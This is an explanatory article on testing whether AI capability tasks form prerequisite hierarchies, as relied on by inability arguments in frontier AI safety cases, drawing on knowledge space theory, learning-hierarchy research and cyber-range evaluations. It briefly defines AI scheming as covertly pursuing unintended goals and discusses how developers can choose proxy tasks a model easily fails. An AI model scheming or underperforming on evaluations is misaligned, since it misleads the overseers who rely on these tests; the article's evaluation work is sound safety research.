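# Testing whether AI capability tasks form a prerequisite hierarchy across models

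## What a prerequisite claim between tasks says, and why safety arguments rely on it

A prerequisite claim about two tasks is the claim that whoever can do the harder one can also do the easier one. For example, a pupil who can do long division on paper can also subtract, because long division uses subtraction at every step. The easier task is called a *precursor* of the harder one, and a set of tasks with a stated order of this kind is called a *prerequisite hierarchy*.

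Developers of large AI models rely on prerequisite claims when they argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous. They cannot safely let a model try to build a biological weapon, so they give it a safer and easier task. If it fails, they conclude that it could not build the weapon either. This conclusion follows only if the safer task is a prerequisite for the dangerous one. Whether it is is an empirical question, which pass and fail results from many models can help answer.

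### The inability argument

This reasoning usually appears in a *safety case*, a kind of document the nuclear and aviation industries used before AI developers took an interest in it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an organised argument, backed by evidence, for the conclusion that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments that can go into one. The most basic is the inability argument, which holds that the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even if someone removed every restriction on it. The paper's analogy is an infant robber who will not steal a diamond because they cannot walk yet.

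Developers rely on this argument more often than they state it. Buhl and colleagues find it implicit in companies' safety frameworks, which set capability thresholds and call for extra mitigations only above them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that developers typically use the evaluations to argue that misuse is implausible because the model lacks the necessary capabilities, so they need no mitigations. The argument has become harder to make as models have improved. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests are not yet enough to rule out a given harmful capability, and some developers have warned that they could not rule out biological, chemical or cyber capabilities in their own models.

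Two terms make the argument easier to state. The *threat task* is the full harmful activity, or the closest safe simulation of it. A *proxy task* is one that evaluators can test safely and whose failure they take as evidence that the model would fail the threat task. In the version that Clymer and colleagues give, the argument has six premises:

1. A red team (a group that plays the attacker) has identified strategies by which users or AI systems could cause the unacceptable outcome if nothing restricted the systems.
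2. The red team has designed proxy tasks such that a system unable to do them is also unable to carry out those strategies.
3. The systems fail the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is extra training aimed at those tasks.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the systems have at the proxy tasks.
5. The systems will go on failing the proxy tasks while they learn, or while people modify them, during deployment.
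6. The red team can hold its own against real users and AI systems at finding harmful strategies.

Premises 3 to 5 concern whether the model fails the proxy task, now and later. They depend heavily on *elicitation*, which is the prompting, tools, training and compute that evaluators use to get the best performance out of a model. Premises 1 and 6 concern whether the red team has thought of the right threats. Only premise 2 connects the proxy task to the dangerous one, so a developer could establish the other five and still be wrong about the danger.

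Premise 2 has the form "if a model fails the proxy task, it fails the threat task". This is logically equivalent to its contrapositive, "if a model passes the threat task, it passes the proxy task". The second wording is more useful for research because it identifies which models to examine, namely those that have passed the threat task.

Clymer and colleagues give three example pairs. For giving terrorists a weapon recipe through a chatbot, the proxy task is correctly answering more than half of a set of questions about bioweapon development. For stealing another model's weights by breaking into a laboratory's servers, it is spotting authentication vulnerabilities from a list of relevant information. For surviving and self-copying on the internet at a profit, it is using a browser to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The last pair is the loosest,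 because a system that made its money by selling software would not need the account. Perhaps every model able to run such a business could also open an account, since both take competent use of a browser, but this would have to be tested.

### Where published safety cases place the link

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument for cyberattacks as a tree of numbered claims. In the branch the paper develops, the threat is that a model lifts a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, or higher, at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. Node A3 uses two suites of capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must find a string hidden in a target system, as a proxy for this threat. In node C4.x, which contains the prerequisite claim, the exercises are adequate if a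 model's failure to score above the threshold implies that the threat is of no concern.

Node C5.1, one level down, gives two alternative reasons for that claim. Either the exercises resemble the necessary steps of the attack, or they predict success at essential tasks in some other way. The first reason is stronger, because failure at a necessary step rules out the attack, while failure at an exercise that merely predicts success only makes the attack less likely. Goemans and colleagues also define proxy tasks by correlation with the high-level capability, which is weaker than the implication that C4.x needs.

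Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) studied the same template in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. They describe its substitution steps as turning something measured into something useful, and they want the warrant for each step stated openly. They also worked through a small fragment of the case, about how fast a developer could detect a new kind of attack and take the system offline. The fragment had seven components, all of which had to hold, so 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each (0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95). A prerequisite claim in a chain of that length would face the same standard, and an expert's opinion that the exercises look relevant is unlikely to meet it.

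In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) place the link earlier, between capabilities, before any tasks are written. They define scheming as an AI system covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The paper breaks capability evaluation into four steps: draw a graph of the relevant capabilities, define tasks that measure them, run the tasks, and combine the results into a probability that the model has the capability at the top of the graph. The arrows in the graph stand for "dependencies or influences". For example, a model that can't do reconnaissance cannot attack if reconnaissance is a dependency, but can still attack, though less well, if it is only an influence. In practice, they note, evaluators usually don't draw the graph, so an outsider cannot tell which kind of arrow the conclusion depends on.

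They also argue for a prerequisite claim of their own, that a model unable to reason its way to scheming cannot cause the harms that come from scheming. But they concede that a malicious person could fine-tune a model to plant vulnerabilities in critical code even if the model could never have devised the plan, because the person would supply the missing skill.

Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, states the strictest version of the claim. He defines "precursory capabilities" as "but for" skills, without which a model cannot take a given action, and he wants standards bodies to agree on a taxonomy of them that companies could use as triggers for safety measures. He acknowledges the main objection, which is that people understand capabilities too poorly, and capabilities change too fast, for such a list to be accurate, while an ISO standard typically takes about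 three years. He replies that experts can begin with the parts on which they agree. That would give companies a common list, but experts could still agree on a skill that a model doesn't need.

### Containment, average difficulty and precursors

People who call one task a prerequisite of another may mean any of three things.

**Containment.** The harder task may logically include the easier one. Questions that need several facts are a simple case. To work out which city the author of the theory of relativity was born in, one first has to know who the author was. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) had models answer 1,433 such questions both directly and one sub-question at a time, and recorded every case where the two answers differed. The comparison is useful because a model may not follow the steps that a question's structure suggests. It may have seen the complete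 fact in its training text and give the city without ever identifying the person.

Larger tasks leave more ways to succeed without a particular step. Balesni and colleagues imagine a model that can solve hard physics problems either by deriving an exact answer or by programming a simulation. An evaluator who tested only derivations would underrate a model that is good at simulations. Goemans and colleagues mention a model that cannot learn to copy evaluators' demonstrations but finds a successful strategy they had not thought of. Both groups raise this as a problem of elicitation, but it is equally a problem for prerequisite claims, because a model may be able to skip a step that every human attacker takes.

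**Average difficulty.** The proxy task may be easier in that more models pass it. This is the simplest of the three to measure, but it provides little evidence that a model must be able to do the proxy task to do the threat task. Suppose that of 100 models, 60 pass the proxy task and 20 pass the threat task. Those 20 could all be among the 60 that pass the proxy task, or all among the 40 that fail it. The pass rates are the same in both cases, but the prerequisite claim fits every model in the first case and is wrong about all 20 models that pass the threat task in the second.

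The proxy task is a **precursor** of the threat task if every model that can do the threat task, by whatever method, can also do the proxy task. This is the claim that premise 2 requires. Containment supports it only if we also assume that models solve the threat task by carrying out the steps it contains.

This requirement can be relaxed, because safety decisions deal in probabilities. Clymer and colleagues require only that the chance of catastrophe stay below some threshold, with 0.1% as their example. A developer can therefore replace "no capable model lacks it" with "hardly any capable model lacks it" and include the remaining doubt in the risk estimate. But someone then has to estimate how rare the exceptions are, and neither containment nor average difficulty provides that number.

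### The one result that counts against the claim

Each model that has attempted both tasks falls into one of four cells. The counts below are invented and continue the example of 100 models.

| | Passes the threat task | Fails the threat task |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes the precursor** | 18 models: the claim could have failed here and did not | 42 models: compatible with the claim, which never made the precursor sufficient |
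| **Fails the precursor** | **2 models: violations** | 38 models: compatible with the claim, but no test of it |

A *violation* is a model that passes the harder task but fails its supposed precursor. Violations appear only in the lower left cell, and a single one refutes the strict claim if both results are genuine. Developers also have the most reason to fear this cell. The model in a safety case has failed the proxy task, which puts it in the bottom row, and the inability argument in effect places it in the right-hand cell without testing it on the harder task.

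The 38 models that failed both the proxy task and the threat task provide little evidence that one is a prerequisite for the other, even though they fit the pattern the developer expects. A very weak model fails almost every task, so it would fail both of these even if they were unrelated.

Counting models that fail both tasks can make the precursor look more reliable than the evidence supports. Of the 40 models that failed the precursor, 2 passed the threat task, a rate of 5%. If the evaluators add 160 old, weak models that fail both, the rate drops to 2 in 200, or 1%. The precursor then looks five times as reliable, although the evaluators have learned nothing about how the tasks are related. The share of violations among models that passed the threat task stays at 2 in 20. Those 20 are the *informative models*, the ones that could have produced a violation.

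A harder proxy task makes violations more likely, because models that can do the target task are more likely to fail the proxy. Developers who want to deploy a model still have an incentive to choose a proxy it will easily fail, which Goemans and colleagues list as one of the weaknesses of their template. Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers replace a proxy with an easier one if they notice it is unusually hard. But models pass easier tasks earlier, and once a model passes the proxy, developers can no longer use failure on the proxy to argue that the model can't do the target task.

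### Why human experience misleads

Prerequisite claims sound plausible partly because they hold so well for people. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab points out that someone who can solve a doctoral-level chemistry problem can nearly always answer an everyday question about space or time, whereas AI models "routinely invert this ordering". *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) also starts from the observation that language models solve challenging problems while often failing simpler ones. People mostly learn elementary skills before they can do expert work, and they keep using those skills afterwards, but training on vast amounts of text doesn't impose that sequence.

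The Policy Lab ran into this problem when it tried to place groups of people on a difficulty scale built from AI models' scores. With every benchmark included, average people ranked as more capable than domain experts. This is weak evidence about skill orders, partly because data were missing. Average people had taken mostly common-sense tests and none of the hard scientific ones. Still, the Lab got a sensible ranking only after it removed 8 of the 38 benchmarks and kept those on which difficulty for people and for AI roughly agree.

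Evaluators draw on human experience at two points in an inability argument. They ask experts which steps an attack requires, and the attackers those experts know are people. They also use human scores to set the pass mark, as Goemans and colleagues would do by calibrating the threshold on the exercises to how non-experts and apprentices score. A low score may be good evidence that a person cannot find vulnerabilities in real infrastructure, but a model with the same score may have a different mix of skills.

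## Writing down the expected order of tasks before testing it

Evaluators can always find an order of tasks that fits their results. They start from a *response matrix*, a table of passes and fails with one row per model and one column per task. Suppose they call one task a precursor of another whenever every model that passed the second also passed the first. The resulting hierarchy has no violations, but only because this rule excludes every pair of tasks where a model passed the second and failed the first.

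Some of the links found this way will be coincidences, especially if few models have passed the harder task. Suppose three models have passed the threat task, and evaluators look for precursors among twenty unrelated, easier tasks. If each model has an 80% chance of passing each easier task, the chance that all three pass a given one is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. About ten of the twenty would therefore look like perfect precursors. A developer could use any of these ten as a proxy task and truthfully report that every model that passed the threat task had also passed the proxy, but the next model to pass the threat task would still have a 20% chance of failing the proxy.

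Evaluators can avoid this by writing the order down before they see the results. An order taken from the data can still suggest hypotheses, but evaluators then have to test it on models whose results were not used to produce it.

### Knowledge states and the closure rule

*Knowledge space theory* provides a precise way to write an order down. Jean-Paul Doignon, a mathematician, and Jean-Claude Falmagne, a cognitive scientist, introduced it in 1985 because they thought a single test score described a student's knowledge too crudely. *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces* (Doignon and Falmagne, 2015) explains that an assessment should instead find the student's *knowledge state*, the exact set of problem types the student has mastered. Millions of students have used ALEKS, a teaching program based on the theory. For an AI model, the knowledge state is the set of tasks the model has mastered.

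The prerequisite relation in knowledge space theory is called a *surmise relation*. Steiner and Hochweber (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Next-Step Recommendations with Knowledge Space Theory*, write p ≤ q when mastery of q implies mastery of p. In that case p is a precursor of q, and someone who sees a student solve q can surmise that the student could also solve p.

The relation determines which states are possible. If p ≤ q, any state that contains q must also contain p. The set of all states that obey this closure rule is the *knowledge space*. A model whose results break the rule counts as a violation.

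The theory also makes assumptions about learning, for example that a student can get from a smaller state to a larger one by mastering one item at a time. Tests of AI models don't need these assumptions, because they compare finished models regardless of how each one acquired its skills. The basic theory assumes that a pass always shows mastery and a fail always shows the lack of it, though later versions add probabilities for lucky guesses and careless errors.

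### Three hypotheses about four tasks

Consider a simulated break-in with four tasks:

- a: scan a network and list the machines and services on it
- b: exploit a software flaw in one of those services
- c: log in to one of those services with a leaked password
- d: carry out the full attack, which ends with copying a protected file

Four tasks give 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of passes. The table shows which of these sets each of three hypotheses allows. The symbol ∅ stands for the state of a model that passes none of the tasks.

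| Hypothesis | Allowed states | Number |
|---|---|---|
| b needs a, c needs b, and d needs c (a chain) | ∅, {a}, {a,b}, {a,b,c}, {a,b,c,d} | 5 |
| b and c each need a, and d needs both b and c | ∅, {a}, {a,b}, {a,c}, {a,b,c}, {a,b,c,d} | 6 |
| b and c each need a, and d needs a and either b or c | ∅, {a}, {a,b}, {a,c}, {a,b,c}, {a,b,d}, {a,c,d}, {a,b,c,d} | 8 |

The chain and the six-state hypothesis both predict that any model able to do the full attack also passes the other three tasks. They differ only over {a,c}, the state of a model that can use leaked passwords but can't exploit software flaws. Such a model would refute the chain without affecting the safety argument, so a developer has no reason to claim the chain. The number of unneeded claims grows quickly with the number of tasks. A chain of 20 tasks contains 190 precursor claims, one for each pair, and a safety argument may need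 only a few.

The eight-state hypothesis is the most realistic of the three for this attack, because a model that gets in through a software flaw doesn't need a password. A model that fails c cannot do d under the six-state hypothesis, but under the eight-state hypothesis it could be in any of the states ∅, {a}, {a,b} and {a,b,d}, and the last includes the full attack. To rule out the full attack, the developer therefore has to show that the model fails both b and c, or that it fails a.

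### Why a partial order cannot express alternative routes

A *partial order* is a set of statements of the form "this task needs that one", which may leave some pairs of tasks unordered. If two states both obey these statements, the tasks they share also form an allowed state, because each shared task has its prerequisites in both states. The eight-state hypothesis doesn't have this property. The states {a,b,d} and {a,c,d} are both allowed and share only a and d, but {a,d} is not allowed, because a model in that state would have completed the attack without being able to use either way in.

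Partial orders correspond exactly to the knowledge spaces in which the union and the intersection of any two states are also states (setting aside spaces in which two tasks always occur together). Doignon and Falmagne cite this general result, which Garrett Birkhoff proved in 1937. In knowledge spaces generally, only the union has to be a state. Doignon and Falmagne remark that the intersection requirement does not make good pedagogical sense.

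A developer who used a partial order anyway would have to misstate the hypothesis. If they wrote that d needs both b and c, every model that completed the attack with only one of them would count as a violation. If they wrote that d needs only a, the order would allow nine states, including {a,d}, so a model that completed the attack with neither b nor c would wrongly count as consistent with the hypothesis.

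The theory solves this by listing the alternatives for each task as *clauses*. A clause for a task is a minimal set of tasks that includes the task and satisfies its prerequisites. In the example, d has two clauses, {a,b,d} and {a,c,d}, while a, b and c have one each: {a}, {a,b} and {a,c}. A set of tasks is an allowed state if it contains at least one clause for every task in it.

Doignon and Falmagne give a realistic example with ten problem types from beginning algebra, where 34 of the 1,024 possible sets are allowed states. Graphing a line from its equation has two clauses. Both include plotting a point, multiplying a decimal by a whole number, adding integers and finding equivalent fractions. The first also includes graphing integer functions, and the second also includes multiplying two binomials and working with quotients of expressions containing exponents. Multiplying binomials is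 not an obvious step in drawing a line, so the second clause may describe what students have usually learned by that point. If so, there is less reason to expect it to hold for an AI model.

Each alternative route makes a hypothesis harder to refute, because it allows more states. Dropping a link has the same effect. If b and c no longer needed a, the eight states would become eleven. If evaluators could add a route every time a model's results contradicted the hypothesis, they would never have to give it up and could end up allowing all 16 sets. So they should write the routes down in advance. If they add one later, only models tested after the change provide evidence for the new version.

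### Building the easy task out of the hard one

Evaluators can get an order from the tasks themselves by making the easy task's steps a proper subset of the hard task's steps. Steiner and Hochweber give an example from school mathematics, where finding a linear function's equation from its graph involves identifying the slope and the intercept. Such containment makes the easy task a precursor only for solvers who follow those steps.

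*Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?* (Cui, Do and Sachan, 2026) argues that dependencies in mathematics should apply to any reliable reasoner, because they come from the subject and not from human psychology. On this view, a model that fails 3 + 3 but solves 3 × 3 has probably memorised the answer or matched a surface pattern. That may be a fair criticism of the model's reasoning, but it doesn't support an argument that a model is unable to do a dangerous task, because the model could still complete the task from memory.

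Evaluators can design a simulation to block other routes. If the only path to the protected file runs through one server, every model that copies the file must have got into that server. This guarantee doesn't extend to real networks, which have other ways in. A developer who wants to draw conclusions about real networks must argue that each of these ways requires the same skill.

A step can also become harder when evaluators test it separately. During a full attack, a model may be able to try an exploit, read the error message and try again. If the separate test allows only one attempt, a model could fail it and still complete the same step within the attack. The easy task should therefore give models at least as much information and at least as many attempts as the hard one does.

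Commons, Li and colleagues apply task analysis more generally in their model of hierarchical complexity, which uses each task's structure to assign it an order of difficulty before anyone attempts it. These orders form an ordinal scale, so they can show that one task is more complex than another, but not which simpler tasks the harder one depends on.

### Asking experts, and the history of learning hierarchies

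Experts can propose an order without seeing any model's results, and they can include threat tasks that no model has attempted. One standard method in knowledge space theory is to ask them whether someone who has failed all the tasks in a given set would also fail a further task. This question suits inability arguments because it has the same form as the claim the developer wants to make. It also allows for alternative routes to a task, since an expert can answer that failing b would not rule out passing d, but that failing both b and c would.

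What experts cannot guarantee is that they are right. Educators had to deal with this problem when they tried to validate *learning hierarchies*, which the American psychologist Robert Gagné developed in the early 1960s. He started from a target skill and asked what a learner would have to be able to do first, then asked the same question about each answer. To check a link between two neighbouring skills, he calculated

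P = (A + B) / (A + B + C),

where A is the number of learners who passed both skills, B the number who failed both, and C the number who passed the higher skill but failed the lower. The formula leaves out learners who passed only the lower skill. A value of about 0.90 or more counted as verification.

Phillips and Kane (1974), in *On Validating Learning Hierarchies*, tested whether this index could detect a wrong order. They divided whole-number addition into 33 levels with three questions each, and counted a level as passed if a child answered two of the three correctly. In grades 3 to 6, 111 children took the test in the order given by the task analysis, and another 111 took a version with the levels partly shuffled. All but one of the links reached 0.90 in the analysed order, and all but three did in the shuffled order. The index averaged 0.97 for the analysed order and was almost as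 high, at 0.96, for the shuffled one.

Phillips and Kane only partially shuffled the levels, keeping the easier half ahead of the harder half, and a complete shuffle might have scored lower. But their explanation doesn't depend on how complete the shuffle was. Children who had mastered both levels, or neither, raised P whatever the order, and Phillips and Kane thought it inappropriate to include them.

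Adding weak AI models would inflate P in the same way. If 60 of 100 models pass a proxy task and 20 pass an unrelated threat task, about 12 will pass both, 32 will fail both and 8 will be violations, so P is 44/52, or 0.85. Adding 160 models that fail both raises P to 204/212, or 0.96, and the link counts as verified.

The weakest link in the analysed order scored 0.84, below Gagné's threshold, which counted against the order. Phillips and Kane still treated the order as verified by Gagné's procedure, because 0.84 was far above the 0.25 to 0.50 he expected from chance. Evaluators who want an order to be refutable have to decide before testing what result would make them drop a link.

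Richard White and R. M. Clark published a stricter method in 1973, the "test of inclusion", which looks for learners who have the higher skill without the lower and allows for measurement error. Murray applied it to a hypothesised hierarchy at three levels of stringency, and recorded the number of exceptions to each link and the level at which the link was valid. Calling a link "valid" therefore means little unless the researcher also states how many exceptions the test allowed. Educators had still not settled on a method by 1979, when Barton proposed another in *A new statistical procedure for the analysis of hierarchy validation data*.

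Having experts write the order is also expensive. In *How Well Do LLMs Predict Prerequisite Skills?*, Le and Abel (2025) tested whether language models could propose prerequisites instead. They asked 13 models to list the prerequisites of 3,196 skills from ESCO, a European classification of skills and occupations. Several models produced lists close to those of the experts. However, Le and Abel measured closeness by text similarity, so a high score doesn't show that either list is correct.

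Steiner and Hochweber's results are less encouraging. They gave six models lists of tasks on linear functions, together with the tasks a student had already mastered, and asked which tasks the student could learn next. The models' answers were exactly right 61.3% of the time when the models had only the task descriptions, 62.8% when they first had to work out the prerequisites, and 96.3% when the prompt supplied the prerequisites. The models were far better at applying an order than at reconstructing one. Part of this gap may come from the reference order, since some of its links could reflect teaching choices that nobody could infer from the descriptions.

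### Curricula and maps of attack stages

One advantage of a published curriculum is that its writers fixed the order publicly, without knowing which models would be tested. Cui and colleagues took their order from the New York State mathematics standards, which contain 480 concepts and the dependencies between them. They applied it to 4,118 questions, counting one question as a prerequisite of another only if every concept in the first was a prerequisite of some concept in the second.

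They used a language model to label the concepts each question involved. When they checked 400 questions by hand, 317 (79.3%) were labelled correctly. A link between two questions depends on the labels of both, so if the errors are independent, both labels are right in only about 63% of pairs. Some mislabelled pairs will still have the correct link by chance, but others will produce violations caused by the labelling errors rather than by the models. An evaluator who maps cyber exercises onto a list of attack skills would face the same problem.

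Curricula also mix two kinds of prerequisite. Steiner and Hochweber distinguish those that come from the mathematical operations a task requires from those that only reflect the sequence a school has chosen. The two can be hard to tell apart in students' test results because, as Phillips and Kane point out, children who learned skills in a particular sequence will show that sequence in their answers. Even for students, the order is far from exact. In Cui and colleagues' data, students satisfied the prerequisites for only 72.7% of their correct answers.

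The best-known map of attack stages, the "cyber kill chain" from the defence company Lockheed Martin, divides an intrusion into seven stages in chronological order, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective. An attacker gains access before stealing files, but a model that cannot gain access may still be very good at finding and copying files once someone lets it in. If evaluators test the stages separately, such a model does not violate anything the safety argument depends on.

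A stage map therefore supports the claim that each stage is a precursor of the full attack, but not that each stage is a precursor of the next. With three stages and one full attack, this weaker claim allows nine states, while a chain allows five. Even the weaker claim can fail if an attacker can skip a stage, for example by buying stolen passwords.

### Ranking tasks by human completion time

Evaluators can also time skilled people on each task and treat the quicker tasks as precursors of the slower ones. This requires little judgement and produces an order before any model has attempted the tasks. But it orders every pair of tasks, even unrelated ones. A person might need ten minutes for a logic puzzle and four hours to transcribe a long recording, but there is no reason to expect that every model that can transcribe the recording can also solve the puzzle.

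Completion time predicts average difficulty at best, and a proxy task needs to be more than easier on average. Evaluators could claim a link between two tasks only when the harder one takes people, say, ten times as long. That would remove many of the weakest claims, but it wouldn't show what the remaining pairs of tasks have in common. Time is more useful as a check on the other sources. If experts call one task a necessary step of another, but skilled people take longer on the step than on the whole task, those people are probably doing the whole task some other way.

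### Keeping a record of the order

Whichever source evaluators use, they will probably want to revise the order as results come in. *The Computational Assessment Stack* (von Davier, 2026) proposes a way to track such changes in educational tests. Von Davier would store a test's structure as a machine-readable graph and record who or what introduced each link, when, and on what basis. Each link would also be labeled expert-asserted, data-confirmed or data-contested, and any conclusion would refer to the version of the graph that supported it. She stresses that this record shows which assumptions a conclusion depends on, but not whether they are correct.

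For the simulated break-in, an entry might read "d needs a and either b or c", followed by the names of the security specialists who proposed it, the date, the share of exceptions they would tolerate, and the status "expert-asserted". If a model later completed the attack with neither b nor c, the evaluators would mark the link as "data-contested". They could then add the new route in a second version of the entry, but the status would return to "expert-asserted" until they had tested that version on other models.

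## Choosing the models and collecting pass and fail data

Once evaluators have written down the expected order, they need a response matrix to test it against. They choose the models, decide how many attempts and how much compute each model gets, and set a *mastery rule*, which turns repeated attempts at a task into a pass or a fail. A poor choice at any step can create false violations of the expected order or hide real ones.

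### Models on both sides of each task

Only models that pass the harder task can produce a violation, so the panel needs as many of them as possible. It also needs models that fail the harder task, for comparison. Suppose 20 models pass the threat task and 19 of them pass the proxy, a violation rate of 5%. If 95% of the models that fail the threat task also pass the proxy, the two tasks may be unrelated. If only 30% of them pass it, failing the proxy is 14 times as common among models that can't do the threat task (70% against 5%), so failing it is evidence that a model can't do the threat task. The best comparison models narrowly fail the threat task, because very weak models fail everything, whether or not the tasks are related.

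A proxy that nearly every model passes therefore carries little information. So does a threat task that nearly every model fails, because it leaves almost no informative models. The ADeLe Team, which rates tasks by the abilities they demand, makes a similar point about factor analysis, a method for finding the abilities behind a set of scores. The method cannot detect an ability that most models share, or that most lack, because it explains no differences between them.

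Both problems occur in the cyber tests of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on nearly every attempt at the longest tasks in AISI's suite of short exercises. AISI also has two cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model must attack from start to finish. Both models had completed the first, "The Last Ones", but only Mythos Preview had completed the second, "Cooling Tower", so any claim about the precursors of "Cooling Tower" depended on that one model's results.

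In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) recommend a panel of 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations for finding faulty test questions. They found more faulty questions as they added models and organisations. For a prerequisite test, a panel of that size could still include too few models that pass the threat task, perhaps only three of 80.

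### How many attempts

Language models give different answers on different runs, so one attempt is a poor guide to what a model can do. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that many papers give only the success rate on a first attempt, too often from a single run. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that zero successes in N attempts does not mean that the probability of success is zero. After ten failures, a success rate of up to 26% per attempt is still compatible with the data at the 95% level. Evaluators who treat ten failures on the threat task as proof that a model cannot do it may therefore miss an informative model.

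The number of attempts should be the same for both tasks, or evaluators should correct for the difference. The usual tool is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model succeeded c times in N attempts, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of N. Suppose a model made 20 attempts at the precursor, with two successes, but only ten at the threat task. Its pass@10 on the precursor is 1 − C(18, 10)/C(20, 10), or 76%, and evaluators can compare this with its pass@10 on the threat task.

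### Matching compute budgets, feedback and tools

Models can also fail because they run out of tokens, the units of text they read and write, especially on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) found that no model completed "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens. A model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week of work.

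Evaluators tend to give hard tasks larger budgets, which can produce false violations of the hierarchy. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens for each of its short exercises and up to 100 million for the ranges. Under the smaller budget, GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest exercises, but not at the sixth. Without the cap, it solved the sixth on every attempt. Suppose that exercise had been labeled a precursor of the range "The Last Ones", and passing it had required success on every attempt. GPT-5.5 would then have counted as a violation, because it completed the range in three of ten attempts. AISI had a good reason for the low cap, which was to make results comparable over time, but the cap makes the scores unsuitable for comparison with results from the ranges.

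If the token budget on the threat task is too small, a capable model can fail the task and drop out of the informative group. If that model also fails the precursor, the test misses a real violation. The precursor's budget needs to be at least as large as the threat task's, and the threat task's budget needs to be large enough that more tokens would hardly help.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) offers a way to check the second condition. It classes the remaining growth as weak if performance rises by less than one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. On a set of medical questions, all six models tested levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. On 71 cyber exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so a fail at the cap may only mean that the evaluators stopped too early. AISI has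 also described looking for the budget at which each success costs least. That saves money, but a determined attacker may be willing to pay more per success than an evaluator.

Feedback also affects scores. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly, and in one condition told them whether each answer was correct. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of expert questions, repeated submission raised scores by 25 percentage points with this feedback and 9 without it. Attackers often get such feedback automatically, since they can see when a login fails. The precursor task should therefore give the model at least as much feedback as the threat task does, and use the same software tools and the same program for running the model.

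### The mastery rule

Using different pass rules for the precursor and the threat task can produce a false violation of the hierarchy. Suppose a model succeeds on 40% of its attempts at the precursor and 10% of its attempts at the threat task, so it is more reliable on the easier task, as the hierarchy predicts. If evaluators require a 50% success rate on the precursor, the model fails it. If they require only at least one success in ten attempts on the threat task, the model has a 65% chance of passing (1 − 0.9¹⁰). When it passes, they would report a violation because it passed the threat task but failed the precursor.

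The table shows how often this model would produce a violation under four choices of rule, assuming that its attempts are independent.

| Rule | Passes the precursor | Passes the threat task | Appears as a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5 of 10 on the precursor, at least 1 of 10 on the threat task | 37% | 65% | 41% |
| At least 1 of 10 on both | 99% | 65% | 0.4% |
| At least 2 of 5 on both | 66% | 8% | 3% |
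| At least 5 of 10 on both | 37% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

McFadyen and colleagues use the two-of-five rule to exclude lucky successes. The strictest rule produces the fewest violations, but only because the model almost never passes the threat task. Requiring repeated successes would be a mistake if an attacker could try ten times. In that case, one success in ten is a sensible standard for the threat task, and evaluators should apply it to the precursor too.

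The developer's safety case has to use the same pass/fail rule. If the developer counts the proxy as failed whenever the success rate is below 50%, the model in the example fails the proxy but can do the threat task. The 41% in the first row is an artefact if the question is which skills depend on which, but for the developer it is the chance of wrongly declaring this model safe.

Current models' results depend heavily on the rule for counting a task as mastered. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave each model 20 attempts at 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once, but its estimated chance of solving a task 20 times out of 20 averaged 18%. More than three-quarters of its results would change from pass to fail if mastery required twenty successes instead of one. The rule also affects how models rank. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on single attempts but second on solving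 a task every time. Evaluators should fix the rule before testing and publish the number of successes and attempts for each model on each task, so that others can apply a different rule.

### Refusals, grading errors and missing cells

A refusal does not show that a model lacks a skill. The inability argument is about what a model could do without restrictions, so evaluators should test versions without refusal training where they can, and record any remaining refusals separately from fails. Refusals can produce false violations of the hierarchy when the precursor sounds more alarming than the threat task. For example, a model may refuse a direct question about a pathogen but attempt a laboratory simulation that needs the same knowledge and never names the pathogen.

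Grading programs also mark correct answers as fails. Truong and colleagues examined the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and found that about 30 were faulty, with 93% of the faults in the grading. On one question the program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, had to regrade all his results because his first grader misread long answers. The correction changed Llama-4-Maverick's accuracy by 26 percentage points. Evaluators will reread the transcripts when they find a violation, but they should also reread some of the precursor passes by informative models. Otherwise they will find only the mistakes that count against the hierarchy.

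Many cells in a response matrix are empty. In McFadyen and colleagues' study, only two of the 12 models, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, have results on all seven benchmarks. Counting an empty cell as a fail is misleading, and dropping every model with a gap can be just as misleading. For a set of graduate-level science questions, Chen used only the 52 of his 67 models that had complete results, which excluded the newest reasoning models because his budget ran out before they finished. In a prerequisite test, those models are the most likely to pass the threat task.

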